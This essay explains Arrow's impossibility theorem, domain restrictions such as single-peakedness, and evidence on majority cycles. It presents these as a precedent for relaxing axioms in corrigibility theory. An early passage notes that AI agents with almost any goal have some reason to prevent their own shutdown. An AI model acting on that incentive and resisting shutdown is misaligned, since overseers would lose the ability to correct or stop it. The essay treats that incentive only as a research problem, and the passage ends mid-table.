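# Arrow's impossibility theorem as a precedent for relaxing axioms in corrigibility theory

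## What does Arrow's theorem say, and why does it leave a choice of what to give up?

Arrow's impossibility theorem is a result in social choice theory, the study of how groups can make decisions when their members have different preferences. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), the economist Kenneth Arrow listed a few modest-looking conditions for any method of combining individual rankings of some options into one group ranking, and proved that no method meets them all. Anyone who wants such a method has to drop or weaken one of the conditions. Economists, philosophers and political scientists have disagreed about which one for more than seventy years.

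Researchers face a similar disagreement about AI agents. An agent is corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction and shutdown by its operators. This is hard to arrange because an agent with almost any goal will do worse at it once switched off, and so has some reason to prevent shutdown. Researchers looking for preferences that would remove this reason have proved their own impossibility theorems, which show that an agent that reliably shuts down on request cannot satisfy certain conditions together, even though each is plausible alone. They too must decide which condition to give up, and whether they have any reason to do so other than escaping the theorem. One candidate is completeness, which Arrow's theorem also assumes.

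### Three voters and a cycle

Three people rank three options, A, B and C, from best to worst. Person 1's ranking is A, B, C, person 2's is B, C, A, and person 3's is C, A, B. A majority vote then decides between each pair of options.

Persons 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A beats B by two to one. Persons 1 and 2 prefer B to C, so B beats C by two to one. Together, these results would rank A above C, but persons 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so C beats A by two to one.

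So the majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and these preferences can't be ranked from better to worse. No option is best, since each one loses to another, and a three-way tie would contradict all three votes. A chairman who chooses the order of the votes can get any result he likes. If A faces B first, A wins and then loses to C. If B faces C first, B wins and then loses to A. If A faces C first, C wins and then loses to B.

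Each of the three voters has a consistent ranking, but majority rule combines them into an inconsistent one. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785. Arrow thought that Congress had recently run into it over federal aid to education, where the options were no aid, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and parochial schools.

A more sophisticated method than majority rule might do better. Most people who worked on the problem before Arrow, including Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll), studied the faults of particular methods. Arrow instead began with properties that one might want any method to have, and asked which methods have them.

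### Orderings, profiles and social welfare functions

Arrow's framework starts from a fixed set of options, written *x*, *y*, *z* and so on, and a fixed number of people, 1 to *n*. Each person has a relation *R* over the options, where *x R y* means that *x* is at least as good as *y* in that person's eyes. Two properties make this relation an ordering:

- Completeness: for any two options *x* and *y*, either *x R y* or *y R x*, or both.
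- Transitivity: if *x R y* and *y R z*, then *x R z*.

A person is indifferent between *x* and *y* if both *x R y* and *y R x* hold, and strictly prefers *x* if only *x R y* holds. An ordering can therefore contain ties, but completeness rules out pairs in which the person considers neither option at least as good as the other. Arrow defined rational preferences as those that satisfy completeness and transitivity, and he assumed that every individual's preferences do.

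A profile is a list ⟨*R*₁, …, *R*ₙ⟩ with one ordering for each person, such as the three rankings in the voting cycle. A social welfare function is a rule *f* that turns each admissible profile into a group ranking, *f*⟨*R*₁, …, *R*ₙ⟩, and its domain is the set of admissible profiles. Majority rule and points systems are both attempts at such a function.

The function has to work for many profiles because people choose the method, such as a constitution, before they know what everyone's preferences will be.

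More contentiously, the function uses only each person's ranking of the options, not the strength of their preferences. Arrow held that one person's utility cannot meaningfully be added to another's, so there would be no sensible way to use information about strength. This restriction is not on the usual list of his conditions because it is part of the function's definition, but it is still a premise, and several later ways of escaping the theorem relax it.

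### The five conditions

Arrow restated his conditions in 1963, and they have since settled into a standard form, which is also the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014):

- Unrestricted domain: the function covers every possible list of *n* orderings of the options. Three options have 13 orderings, counting ties, so for three people that means 13³, or 2,197, profiles.
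- Social ordering: for every profile in the domain, the group ranking is itself an ordering, complete and transitive.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers *x* to *y*, the group ranking puts *x* strictly above *y*.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no dictator, meaning a person such that, for every pair of options and every profile, the group ranking puts *x* strictly above *y* whenever that person strictly prefers *x* to *y*.
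- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): if each person's preference between *x* and *y* is the same in two profiles, then the group ranking of *x* and *y* is also the same in both.

IIA requires the group's ranking of two options to depend only on how each person ranks those two. Suppose that in a second profile person 1 ranks the options B, A, C, person 2 ranks them C, A, B, and person 3 ranks them B, C, A. Opinions about B differ a good deal from those in the voting cycle, but in both profiles person 1 prefers A to C while persons 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The group must therefore rank A and C the same way in both. Majority rule satisfies IIA because it decides between A and C by counting how many people prefer each to the other. A points system can violate it, because moving B up or down someone's list can change how many points A and C receive.

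Arrow's theorem is that, with three or more options and finitely many people, no social welfare function meets all five conditions. With only two options, majority rule meets all five, because transitivity only restricts rankings of three or more options.

Arrow's 1950 list of conditions was slightly different. Instead of weak Pareto, he required that an option not fall in the group ranking because individuals come to like it more, and that no group preference be fixed in advance regardless of what people want. From these two conditions and IIA, he derived the rule that unanimous preferences prevail. To keep the proof short, he wrote it out only for two people, but noted that the result holds for any number.

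### How the proof works

Nobody disputes the mathematics, and Peter Gammie's *Arrow's General Possibility Theorem* formalises it in Isabelle, a program that checks proofs line by line, following a version by the economist Amartya Sen. Most published proofs share a two-step plan, as Cato notes before offering a different one. The plan is worth following because it shows where the proof uses each condition.

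A group of people is decisive for *x* over *y* if the social ranking (the function's output) puts *x* above *y* whenever everyone in the group strictly prefers *x* to *y*, whatever anyone else prefers. Weak Pareto makes the whole population decisive over every pair. The proof shrinks this group until one person is left.

The first step is to show that power over one pair spreads to all pairs. Suppose that a group G gets its way on *x* over *y* when everybody outside G has the opposite preference. Pick any third option *z* and consider this profile:

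- Members of G rank *x* first, then *y*, then *z*.
- Everyone else puts *y* above both *x* and *z*, and may rank *x* and *z* in any way at all.

Unrestricted domain requires the function to handle such a profile. G's preference for *x* over *y* prevails, so *x* stands above *y*. Everyone prefers *y* to *z*, so by weak Pareto *y* stands above *z*. Transitivity then puts *x* above *z*. But the profile leaves open how the people outside G rank *x* against *z*, and by IIA the position of *y* cannot affect how those two compare. So *x* stands above *z* in every profile in which all of G prefer it, and G is decisive for *x* over *z*. A mirror-image profile, in which G ranks *z*, *x*, *y* and everyone else puts *x* below the other two, makes G decisive for *z* over *y*. Repeating these steps from the new pairs shows that G is decisive for all the remaining pairs.

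The second step is to show that a decisive group with more than one member contains a smaller decisive group. Split the group into two parts, G₁ and G₂, and consider this profile:

- Members of G₁ rank *x*, *y*, *z*.
- Members of G₂ rank *y*, *z*, *x*.
- Everyone else ranks *z*, *x*, *y*.

This is the voting cycle again, with groups in place of the three voters. G₁ and G₂ together are decisive and both prefer *y* to *z*, so the social ranking puts *y* above *z*. By completeness, it also puts either *x* above *z* or *z* at least as high as *x*. In the first case, G₁ prevails even though everyone else prefers *z* to *x*. By IIA, G₁ prevails whenever preferences between *x* and *z* are split this way, so by the first step it is decisive over every pair. In the second case, *y* is above *z* and *z* is at least as high as *x*, so by transitivity *y* is above *x*. Only G₂ prefers *y* to *x*, so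 by the same reasoning G₂ is decisive over every pair.

If we start with the whole population and keep splitting the decisive group, we eventually reach a decisive group of one, because the number of people is finite. That person is a dictator, which violates non-dictatorship.

Relaxing any of three assumptions can stop this proof. The second step needs the cyclic profile, which some restrictions on the domain rule out. For instance, the profile cannot occur if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that all the options lie on one shared line and each person likes them less the further they are from a favourite. The second case of the same step needs transitivity to hold through ties, because *z* might be tied with *x*. If only strict preference has to be transitive, the inference fails and the splitting can stop at an oligarchy, a group of several people who decide when they agree and can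 each block when they do not. Every move ends by using IIA to extend a verdict from one specially built profile to all the others. Without IIA, the proof would establish results only for particular profiles and would not show that there is a dictator.

### An inconsistency without a culprit

Arrow proved that five conditions cannot all be true of one function. The proof above ends in a dictator because it starts by assuming the other four conditions, so the theorem is not specifically about dictatorship. One could instead assume that there is no dictator, keep any three of the others, and derive that the remaining one fails, for example that the domain must be restricted or that IIA must fail.

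Each of the five is also a real contributor to the inconsistency. For each one there is a rule that breaks it and meets the other four, assuming an odd number of people, at least three:

| Condition given up | A rule that meets the other four |
| --- | --- |
| Unrestricted domain | Majority rule, where everyone's preferences are single-peaked along the same line |
| Social ordering | Majority rule for all profiles, cycles included |
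| Weak Pareto | One fixed ranking, whatever anybody prefers |
| Non-dictatorship | Person 1's ranking, copied out |
| IIA | A points system in which options score by their place on each person's list |

Some of these are obviously worse than others, and nobody wants the fixed ranking. But people reject it because of their views about what a group decision is for, not because of anything in the theorem.

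After listing his conditions, Arrow added that they are "of course value judgments and could be called into question". People often call them axioms, which can mislead because it suggests the axioms of logic, which are supposed to be almost beyond doubt. Arrow's conditions are demands that someone might make of a procedure, and a demand can be excessive, or can suit one kind of decision but not another.

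The most pessimistic response is to keep all five conditions and conclude that nothing can meet them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this reading to the political scientist William Riker, who argued in 1982 that democracy, if it means government by the will of the people, is an incoherent illusion. This is a legitimate response to an inconsistency, since nothing can fit a description that contradicts itself. But Riker's conclusion also assumes that a popular will must meet all five conditions. Someone may be content with a weaker version than Arrow's, such as a popular will that exists only when opinions are reasonably well structured, or one whose ranking of two options can depend on how people rank a third.

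The opposing view is that the conditions are too strong. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, blames IIA, which he calls "an unfortunate idea", and the mid-century influence of logical positivism, the doctrine that a claim is meaningful only if observation or logic can settle it. He argues that this doctrine led Arrow to impose IIA and most of the profession to treat the theorem as a disturbing paradox, which put many economists off the subject. Sen's Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999), gives a compatible history in which economists in the 1930s came to believe that comparisons of utility between people had no scientific basis, and Arrow followed that consensus. This history does not settle whether IIA should be given up, because there may be good reasons for a condition that people adopted for poor ones. The case against IIA has to rest on what it excludes.

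Sen has a more general argument that impossibility results are no reason to despair. Suppose that a theorist wants to use axioms to pick out one voting method. A short list of axioms will leave many methods standing, so the theorist keeps adding axioms until exactly one method is left. One more axiom would rule out that method too, so any complete axiomatic case for a single method is close to an impossibility, and we should expect social choice theory to keep producing them. Sen thinks we should instead examine the "reach and reasonableness of the axioms". That seems right, but it does not tell us which of Arrow's axioms is unreasonable. On that question, Sen argues separately that Arrow's framework excludes information that social judgments need.

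Arrow's theorem has been described in the literature as being about trying to do too much with too little information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this description to sort the responses to the theorem. One kind of response is to require less of the method, by letting it work for only some profiles or by accepting a group ranking that is not fully transitive. Another is to use more information, by letting the ranking of two options depend on how people place a third or by collecting grades or strengths of preference instead of only rankings.

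The "too little information" half of the remark can be made precise. In *Connecting and Resolving Sen's and Arrow's Theorems*, Donald Saari argues that a method which obeys IIA cannot use the fact that the voters are consistent, because it treats each pair of options in isolation. In the voting cycle, the votes were two to one for A over B, for B over C, and for C over A. Suppose instead that each voter's own preferences are cyclic. Two voters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and the third prefers the exact reverse. The tallies are identical. A method that uses only the tallies cannot distinguish the consistent voters from the cyclic ones, so it is not very surprising that its result is sometimes a cycle.

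Arrow himself began by narrowing the domain, the range of individual preferences that a method must handle. If people's values were similar enough in the right way, the combinations of preferences that cause the trouble would never arise, so a method would not have to handle them. He left his other requirements in place. He saw that his conditions together ruled out comparing one person's utility with another's, and he chose to keep that restriction. He also kept the requirement that the group ranking be transitive. In a footnote he conceded that this was the only remaining requirement that might be open to dispute, but the consequences of dropping it seemed so radical to him that he thought it worthwhile to see what followed from keeping it.

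## Does it help to limit which preferences can occur?

Arrow required an unrestricted domain because he did not want to assume "prior knowledge of the tastes of individuals". This reason is weaker where we do know something about those tastes. Economists often assume that each person judges a state of society only by what he or she consumes in it. Arrow himself held that, if they are right, the function need only cover preferences of that kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of people dividing a pie. If we know that each of them cares only about getting a bigger slice, it makes no sense to demand a rule for the case in which somebody wants a smaller one.

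Restricting the domain is therefore a factual claim about which preferences can occur. Someone could similarly limit the situations that a theorem about shutting down AI agents has to cover. The restriction helps only if the claim is true and rules out the preference profiles that cause the problem. Arrow spent two chapters of his 1951 book on such restrictions (Barberà, Berga and Moreno 2019, *Arrow on domain conditions*), but someone else proposed the most successful one.

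### Preferences along a line

Three bears have to agree on a temperature for their shared pot of porridge. From best to worst, Papa bear ranks the options hot, warm, cold. Mama bear ranks them cold, warm, hot, and Baby bear ranks them warm, hot, cold. Each bear has a different favourite, but majority voting gives a clear group ranking of warm, hot, cold. Warm beats hot with the votes of Mama and Baby, and both warm and hot beat cold with the votes of Papa and Baby.

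These preferences are single-peaked along the line from cold through warm to hot, because each bear likes the options less the further they are from its favourite in either direction. The definition allows any ranking between options on opposite sides of the favourite, so Baby could also have put cold above hot. The bears can disagree about which porridge is good, as long as they all see the choice as one about temperature. In other decisions the line might be the cost of a project or a left-right political spectrum.

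The rankings in the voting cycle, ABC, BCA and CAB, do not fit any line. The middle option of three cannot be anyone's worst, because a person whose favourite is at one end prefers the middle to the far end. But C is person 1's worst option, A is person 2's and B is person 3's, so none of them can go in the middle.

### Black's theorem

In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that majority rule never cycles if the number of voters is odd and their preferences are single-peaked along a common line. The proof is short when nobody's ranking contains ties.

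Let *n* be the number of voters, and let *m* be the median of their favourites on the line. At least (*n* + 1)/2 voters have their favourite at *m* or to its right, and at least (*n* + 1)/2 have it at *m* or to its left.

Everyone whose favourite is at *m* or to its right prefers *m* to any option *x* on its left, because *x* is further than *m* from their favourite in the same direction. They are a majority, so *m* beats *x*. The same argument with left and right swapped shows that *m* also beats every option to its right.

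So the median favourite *m* beats every other option, but Arrow's conditions call for a full ranking, not only a winner. We can get one by removing *m* from the list. Each voter's ranking of the remaining options still falls away on both sides of their favourite among them, so preferences are still single-peaked, and by the same argument one of these options beats all the others. Repeating this until no options are left gives a ranking, in order of removal, in which every option beats all the later ones. The majority relation is therefore complete and transitive.

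Majority rule also meets Arrow's remaining conditions on this domain. It always satisfies IIA and weak Pareto, and it has no dictator as long as the domain is varied enough for each person to be outvoted in some profile. Le Breton and Weymark (2002), in *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains*, state the theorem for a continuous line, such as all possible amounts of spending on a public service, and allow people to be indifferent between options on opposite sides of their favourite.

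### Even numbers and phantom voters

With an even number of voters, ties can make the majority ranking intransitive. Suppose there are only two voters, with rankings CAB and BCA. Both rankings are single-peaked along the line B, C, A. The vote between A and B is a tie, and so is the vote between B and C. If the group ranking treats tied options as equally good, A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C. Transitivity then requires A to be at least as good as C, but both voters prefer C to A.

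One remedy is to add a phantom voter, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1980. The phantom's ballot is a fixed ranking that is single-peaked along the same line, and the procedure counts it with the others. If the phantom's ranking is C, B, A, then C beats B by two to one, B beats A by two to one, and C beats A unanimously. The number of ballots is now odd, so Black's theorem applies.

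Adding the phantom does not violate Arrow's other conditions. Its ranking is the same in every profile, so the result for two options still depends only on how the real voters rank those two, and IIA holds. The real voters outnumber the phantom, so their unanimous preferences still prevail. Le Breton and Weymark describe a general version with one fewer phantom than there are real voters, which makes the total odd for any group size. If the number of real voters is itself odd, half the phantoms can favour one end of the line and half the other, cancelling out and leaving ordinary majority rule. Otherwise the phantoms affect the result. In the two-voter example, the phantom settled both tied votes, so whoever wrote its ranking decided those ties in advance.

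### How much the restriction excludes

Single-peakedness rules out most rankings once there are more than a few options. We can count the strict rankings that fit a given line of *m* options by building them from the worst option up. The worst option has to be at one of the two ends of the line. Once that option is removed, the next worst has to be at one of the two ends of what remains. There are two choices at each step until only one option is left, so 2^(*m*−1) of the *m*! possible rankings fit.

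| Options | Rankings that fit a given line | All strict rankings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 24 |
| 5 | 16 | 120 |
| 10 | 512 | 3,628,800 |

With ten options, only about one ranking in 7,000 fits, and every voter's ranking has to be among these. A single exception breaks the condition. *Computational Aspects of Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates* (2012) gives an example in which many voters rank four options *abcd* and many others rank them *dcba*. These rankings fit only the line *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* (or its reverse). If one more voter ranks them *abdc*, which differs from the first ranking only in its last two places, no line fits everybody.

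But that extra voter would hardly ever cause a majority cycle. Single-peakedness is sufficient but not necessary for avoiding cycles, as we can see by counting the profiles for three voters and three options. Without ties, there are 6³, or 216. If we can choose a different line for each profile, 168 are single-peaked, because at least one option is nobody's worst. In the other 48, each option is one voter's worst, but only 12 of these profiles produce a cycle.

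In 1966, Sen found a weaker condition called value restriction. It requires every set of three options to include one that nobody ranks first among the three, one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks last. Single-peaked preferences meet it because nobody ranks the middle option of any three last. A set of three also meets it if it includes a divisive candidate whom everybody ranks either first or last.

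To see why value restriction prevents cycles, suppose that an odd number of people have strict rankings and that majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one member, so somebody prefers both A to B and B to C, and therefore ranks the options ABC. By the same reasoning, somebody else ranks them BCA and a third person ranks them CAB. Each option is then first for one of these three people, second for another and last for the third, which value restriction forbids. With three voters, value restriction admits 204 of the 216 profiles and excludes only the 12 that cycle.

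Value restriction is also the weakest condition that stops majority rule from cycling, however an odd number of voters choose from a list of permitted strict rankings. Sen proved that any list with this guarantee must satisfy value restriction for every three options (recounted in Markström, Riis and Zhou, 2024, *Arrow's single peaked domains, richness, and domains for plurality*). Arrow had described a condition between Black's and value restriction, under which every three options fit a line but the line can change from one set of three to another. Markström and colleagues counted 1,066,496 structurally different lists of this kind for nine options, including Black's. But each such list, when it is as large as it can be, contains exactly 2^(*m*−1) rankings of *m* options, the same number as Black's. Arrow's condition therefore gives more choice over which rankings to permit, without raising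 the maximum number.

It can also help to order the voters rather than the options. Preferences are single-crossing if the voters can be lined up so that, for any two options, support switches from one to the other at most once along the line. For example, if the options are tax rates and voters are lined up from poorest to richest, the condition holds if, for any two rates, once one voter prefers the lower rate, every richer voter does too. With an odd number of voters, the majority ranking is then the middle voter's ranking.

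### Reasons to care about the line that do not depend on Arrow

Gaertner (2002), in *Domain restrictions*, treats single-peakedness as one case of value restriction but thinks it stands out from the rest, partly because of its effect on strategic voting. It is also unusual among escapes from Arrow's theorem because it is older than the theorem. Black proposed it while studying how majority voting works in committees, not to get round an impossibility result.

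Strategic voting is a separate problem. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about rules that pick one winner from people's rankings. If there are at least three possible winners and people may have any preferences, every such rule either is a dictatorship or sometimes rewards a voter for submitting a false ranking.

This difficulty also disappears on a shared line. Suppose everyone reports a favourite and the rule picks the median. A voter whose true favourite is to the right of the median wants the result to move right. Reporting a favourite even further right has no effect, because the same number of reports still lie on each side. Reporting one to the left of the median either leaves the result unchanged or moves it left, which is worse for that voter. The same reasoning applies in reverse to voters on the left,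 and a voter at the median already has the best possible result. No voter can therefore gain by lying, and Barberà and colleagues add that no group of voters can gain by lying together either.

Moulin then identified all the rules on this domain that nobody can manipulate and that choose an option whenever it is everyone's favourite. They are generalised medians, which combine the reported favourites with phantom voters, which Moulin introduced as points that the rule's designer fixes in advance.

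These results need a stricter form of single-peakedness than Black's theorem, which holds even if the line is different for each profile. Barberà and colleagues cite a 2011 paper by Elizabeth Penn, John Patty and Sean Gailmard, which showed that protection against manipulation by groups is impossible if the line can vary in this way. The line must be the same for every profile, so a designer needs to know before the vote what the choice is about.

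The condition was already useful for understanding committees, and it later solved a problem it was not designed to solve, so blocking Arrow's proof is not the only reason to adopt it. This history helps in judging whether the relaxation is principled, but it does not show that people's preferences meet the condition.

### More than one dimension

Many choices involve more than one consideration. Suppose a town has to decide how much to spend on parks and how much on roads. Each plan is a point on a plane, and each resident has a favourite plan and likes others less the further they are from it. Majority rule can cycle again here, even though these preferences look like the natural extension of single-peakedness from a line to a plane.

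Three plans, A, B and C, lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle. The first resident's favourite lies on the side between A and B, a quarter of the way from A. For this resident, A is the nearest plan, then B, then C, which gives the ranking ABC. The second resident's favourite lies a quarter of the way from B to C, which gives BCA, and the third's lies a quarter of the way from C to A, which gives CAB. These rankings form the voting cycle Condorcet started from.

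The town can't avoid the trouble by finding a better plan either, because every plan loses to some other plan by two votes to one. Three straight lines each pass through two of the residents' favourites, and no point is on all three. Any plan X is therefore off at least one of them, say the line through the favourites of residents 1 and 2. The point on that line nearest to X is closer than X to both of those favourites, so residents 1 and 2 prefer it.

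The same thing happens with more voters, apart from special cases. Charles Plott showed in 1967 that these cases require, roughly, that the voters' favourites balance in opposite pairs around a single point. Gerald Kramer found in 1973 that cycles arise easily once the options form a continuum. Richard McKelvey and Norman Schofield then proved the chaos theorems, which imply that the cycles can be very extensive. Under McKelvey's conditions, a chairman who controls the order of votes can move from any plan to any other through a series of majority votes, even to a plan that nearly everyone dislikes.

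Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, require a majority of 64 per cent to replace one option with another. They give conditions under which no option can then defeat the mean voter's favourite, even when the options differ in several dimensions. This ensures a stable choice, but it is less than Arrow required, because a vote of 60 to 40 leaves neither option the winner, and if we treat all such pairs as tied, the ties need not be transitive.

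Limiting which preferences can occur can protect against strategic voting even when it does not make majority rankings transitive. Barberà and colleagues describe a rule that takes the median of the residents' favourite amounts for parks and, separately, for roads. Suppose each resident prefers one plan to another whenever the first lies between the second and the resident's favourite on both scales. Then no single resident can gain by lying, although majority rankings can still cycle. Groups of residents can sometimes gain by lying, and the rule may choose a plan when another would be better for everybody. The rule also picks only one plan and does not rank the rest.

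### Economic preferences

Arrow's exception for people who care only about their own consumption is similarly disappointing, although it works in the pie example. If each person wants only a bigger slice, each can rank the possible divisions in only one way, so the domain contains a single profile. IIA restricts how the group ranking may change from one profile to another, so it has no effect here. The group could, for instance, rank divisions by the size of the smallest slice, without any dictator.

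With several goods, however, selfish people can still disagree about what they would most like to have, since one may prefer more cake and another more wine. Arrow argued that his impossibility then returns even though everyone is selfish. His argument had a gap, which Julian Blau found and repaired in 1957. Blau also found a problem in the main theorem. Arrow had originally required only that people be able to rank some set of three options in every possible way, and Blau showed that this does not guarantee a dictator when there are more than three options. Arrow therefore adopted the unrestricted domain in his 1963 edition.

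Le Breton and Weymark surveyed later findings about the kinds of preferences that appear in economic models. Some version of Arrow's theorem typically still holds, and single-peaked preferences on a line are the main exception. Le Breton and Weymark explained this with a method that Ehud Kalai, Eitan Muller and Satterthwaite introduced in 1979. The method begins with free triples, which are sets of three options that each person might rank in any way.

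Suppose that all residents of a town want more money for both parks and roads, and do not have to worry about where it comes from. The town's planners can then rule out any preference for spending less on both. But say one plan spends 5 million on parks and 15 million on roads, a second spends 9 million on each, and a third spends 15 million on parks and 5 million on roads. A resident who cares mostly about roads will rank the plans in that order, and one who cares mostly about parks will reverse it. One who wants a balance may put the second plan first, while one who cares about total spending will put it last, since it costs 18 million and the others cost 20 million. All six rankings are possible, so these plans are a free triple.

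From there the argument takes three steps:

- Arrow's theorem applies to the three plans taken on their own. If the rule satisfies IIA and weak Pareto, somebody dictates the group's ranking of them.
- Take another free triple that shares two plans with the first. It also has a dictator. Two different people cannot both dictate the ranking of the shared pair, because they might disagree about it, so it must be the same person.
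- Continue from one overlapping triple to the next. If such chains connect all the pairs about which people can disagree, one person dictates the ranking of every such pair. On the remaining pairs everyone has the same preference, so that person gets their way there as well.

So a restriction can be realistic and exclude a huge number of profiles without affecting the theorem. Its effect depends on whether it leaves connected free triples. The proof cannot begin under single-peakedness on a line, which leaves no free triples because nobody can rank both outer options of a triple above the middle one.

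When goods are private and people are selfish, the argument needs more care, but the conclusion is usually the same. Barberà and colleagues note that small changes to these economic domains sometimes avoid a full dictatorship. Most of the rules this allows are unattractive because they still let someone dictate over part of the options.

### What real preferences look like

Nobody expects every voter in a large electorate to fit one line, so researchers measure how close a group comes, for instance by finding the largest share of its members whose rankings fit a single line. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) asked whether discussion increases this share. The mechanism they had in mind was that discussion may lead people to agree on what the question is, even if they still disagree about the answer. For example,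 people who talk about energy policy may come to see the choice as one between cheap, dirty sources and clean, expensive ones.

Their data came from nine Deliberative Polls, in which organisers interview a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing materials, bring them together for a weekend of small-group discussions and sessions with experts, and then interview them again. Participants ranked between three and five options on each of 13 issues, and the samples ranged from 132 to 343 people. On average, the share whose rankings fit the best line rose by 10 percentage points. The result depended on how much public attention the issue had already received:

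| Prior public attention | Issues | Average share before | Average share after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low: Texas electricity policies, tax sharing in New Haven | 7 | 49% | 63% |
| Moderate: goals for electricity supply in Texas | 3 | 31% | 42% |
| High: New Haven airport, Australian head of state, British monarchy | 3 | 75% | 74% |

The levels in different rows cannot be compared directly, because the share has a minimum that depends on the number of options. If nobody reports ties, some line always fits at least two thirds of the rankings of three options, a third of the rankings of four, and two fifteenths of the rankings of five. All the high-attention issues had three options, so 75 per cent is not far above the minimum. On the British monarchy the figure was 65 per cent before and after, slightly below two thirds because some people reported ties. When List and colleagues adjusted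 for the minimum, the increases were still largest for issues that had received little attention.

Several findings support their explanation. On average, agreement about which option was best fell slightly. On the ten issues with enough factual questions to measure knowledge, the share rose by 15 points among the half of participants who knew more about the issue afterwards and by 5 points among the others. In an experiment within the New Haven poll, half the participants discussed the airport first and half discussed tax sharing first. Most of the movement on tax sharing came during the discussion of it.

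But the study is better evidence that discussion gives preferences more structure than that it prevents cycles, because all 13 issues already had a Condorcet winner (an option that no majority rejected in favour of another) before the weekend. Even the two Texas issues on which the best line fitted only 24 per cent of the participants had one. Discussion may not always help. According to PoliSciData's summary of their 2021 paper, Soroush Rafiee Rad and Olivier Roy found that rational deliberation tends to bring preferences closer to a version of single-peakedness that allows ties at the top, but that strongly opinionated participants can end up with incoherent group preferences.

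Majority cycles are also rare in actual ballots, although voters' preferences often do not fit a line. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, checked large collections of ranked-ballot elections for a candidate who beats every other one in pairwise votes. Such a candidate was missing from 2 of 538 American elections, 14 of 1,070 Scottish council elections and none of 328 Australian elections, or less than 1 per cent overall. This suggests that real electorates have a good deal of structure, because if all rankings were equally likely, even three voters choosing among three options would produce a cycle one time in 18, and the chance would grow with more voters and more options.

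The margins were small in both American exceptions. About 10,000 people voted in a 2021 race for the Minneapolis city council, in which Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. If eight voters who preferred Worlobah to Arab had instead preferred Arab, Arab would have beaten everyone. In a 2022 election for the Oakland school board, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46.

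These figures may understate how often majority rule violates Arrow's conditions, because Arrow required a full ranking and candidates below the winner can form a cycle. Cycles may also be more common outside public elections. Todd and Volić found that only 74 per cent of 22,309 polls on a free internet voting service had a candidate who beat all others. But these polls tended to have many options and few voters, so some of the remaining 26 per cent will be ties rather than cycles.

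Researchers have less evidence about how closely voters fit a line, and it is not encouraging. *Multi-Dimensional Single-Peaked Consistency and Its Approximations* reports that preferences in two sets of election data were far from single-peaked along any one line, but were nearly single-peaked in two dimensions. This is a problem for using Black's theorem, which can fail in two dimensions. Boehmer and Schaar (2022), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, assembled 7,582 further "elections" and found that most had a Condorcet winner. They also found that most of their data had too little structure, such as closeness to single-peakedness, to make voting problems usefully easier for computers. These results are only weak evidence about how people vote, since most of the "voters" are things like weekly tennis rankings, stages of the Tour de France or music charts.

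Single-peakedness does not seem to be the main reason cycles are rare. A cycle needs three opposing groups of opinion to be fairly evenly balanced, and real electorates are usually lopsided enough for one candidate to beat each of the others head-to-head. This is good news for majority rule in practice, but it is weaker than a domain restriction, because the election data show only that cycles have been rare so far, while Black's theorem guarantees that none will occur as long as preferences are single-peaked.

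The difference matters when a cycle occurs. Minneapolis and Oakland still had to fill the seats, so a city that used majority rule would need a second procedure for cycles. Together, the two procedures would form one rule that covers every profile, so Arrow's theorem would apply to it. If that rule always produces a full ranking, respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator, it must violate IIA.

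## Does it help to know how strongly people prefer things?

All these results assume that the method is given only rankings. In the voting cycle, the rankings give no reason to favour any of the three options. If person 1 badly wanted A while the other two hardly cared which option won, A would seem the obvious choice, but a method in Arrow's framework cannot use this information.

### Ordinal and cardinal utility

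Economists often represent a person's preferences with a utility function, which gives higher numbers to options the person likes more. Utility is ordinal if only the order of the numbers matters. Ordinal utilities of 3, 2 and 1 carry the same information as 100, 2 and 1.

Utility is cardinal if the relative sizes of the gaps also mean something. Someone whose utilities for three options are 10, 9 and 0 loses nine times as much by going from the second to the third as from the first to the second. Temperature works the same way. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zero points and units, but a rise that is twice as large as another in Celsius is also twice as large in Fahrenheit.

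Neither kind of utility lets us compare one person's numbers with another's, and Arrow rejected that comparison. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his reasoning, even if we could measure how strongly each person prefers one option to another, we could not say how strong one person's preference must be to outweigh someone else's opposite preference. The economist Lionel Robbins had written in 1938 that "every mind is inscrutable to every other mind".

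### Strength of preference without comparison

In his 1970 book *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*, Sen extended Arrow's framework to test this reasoning. Each person *i* supplies a utility function *U*ᵢ instead of an ordering, and a profile is a list of these functions, ⟨*U*₁, …, *U*ₙ⟩. A social welfare functional turns each profile into a group ranking. Arrow's conditions carry over almost unchanged. For instance, IIA now requires the group ranking of *x* and *y* to be the same in any two profiles where everyone's utilities for *x* and *y* are the same.

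Some differences between the numbers may reflect only the choice of scale, just as the same length is 2.54 in centimetres and 1 in inches. Sen therefore added assumptions about measurement. Each one specifies which profiles carry the same information, and the functional must give those profiles the same group ranking.

Suppose two neighbours, Anna and Ben, can spend a shared fund on either a garden or a wheelchair ramp. Their utilities are:

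| | Garden | Ramp |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anna | 9 | 4 |
| Ben | 1 | 3 |
| Sum | 10 | 7 |

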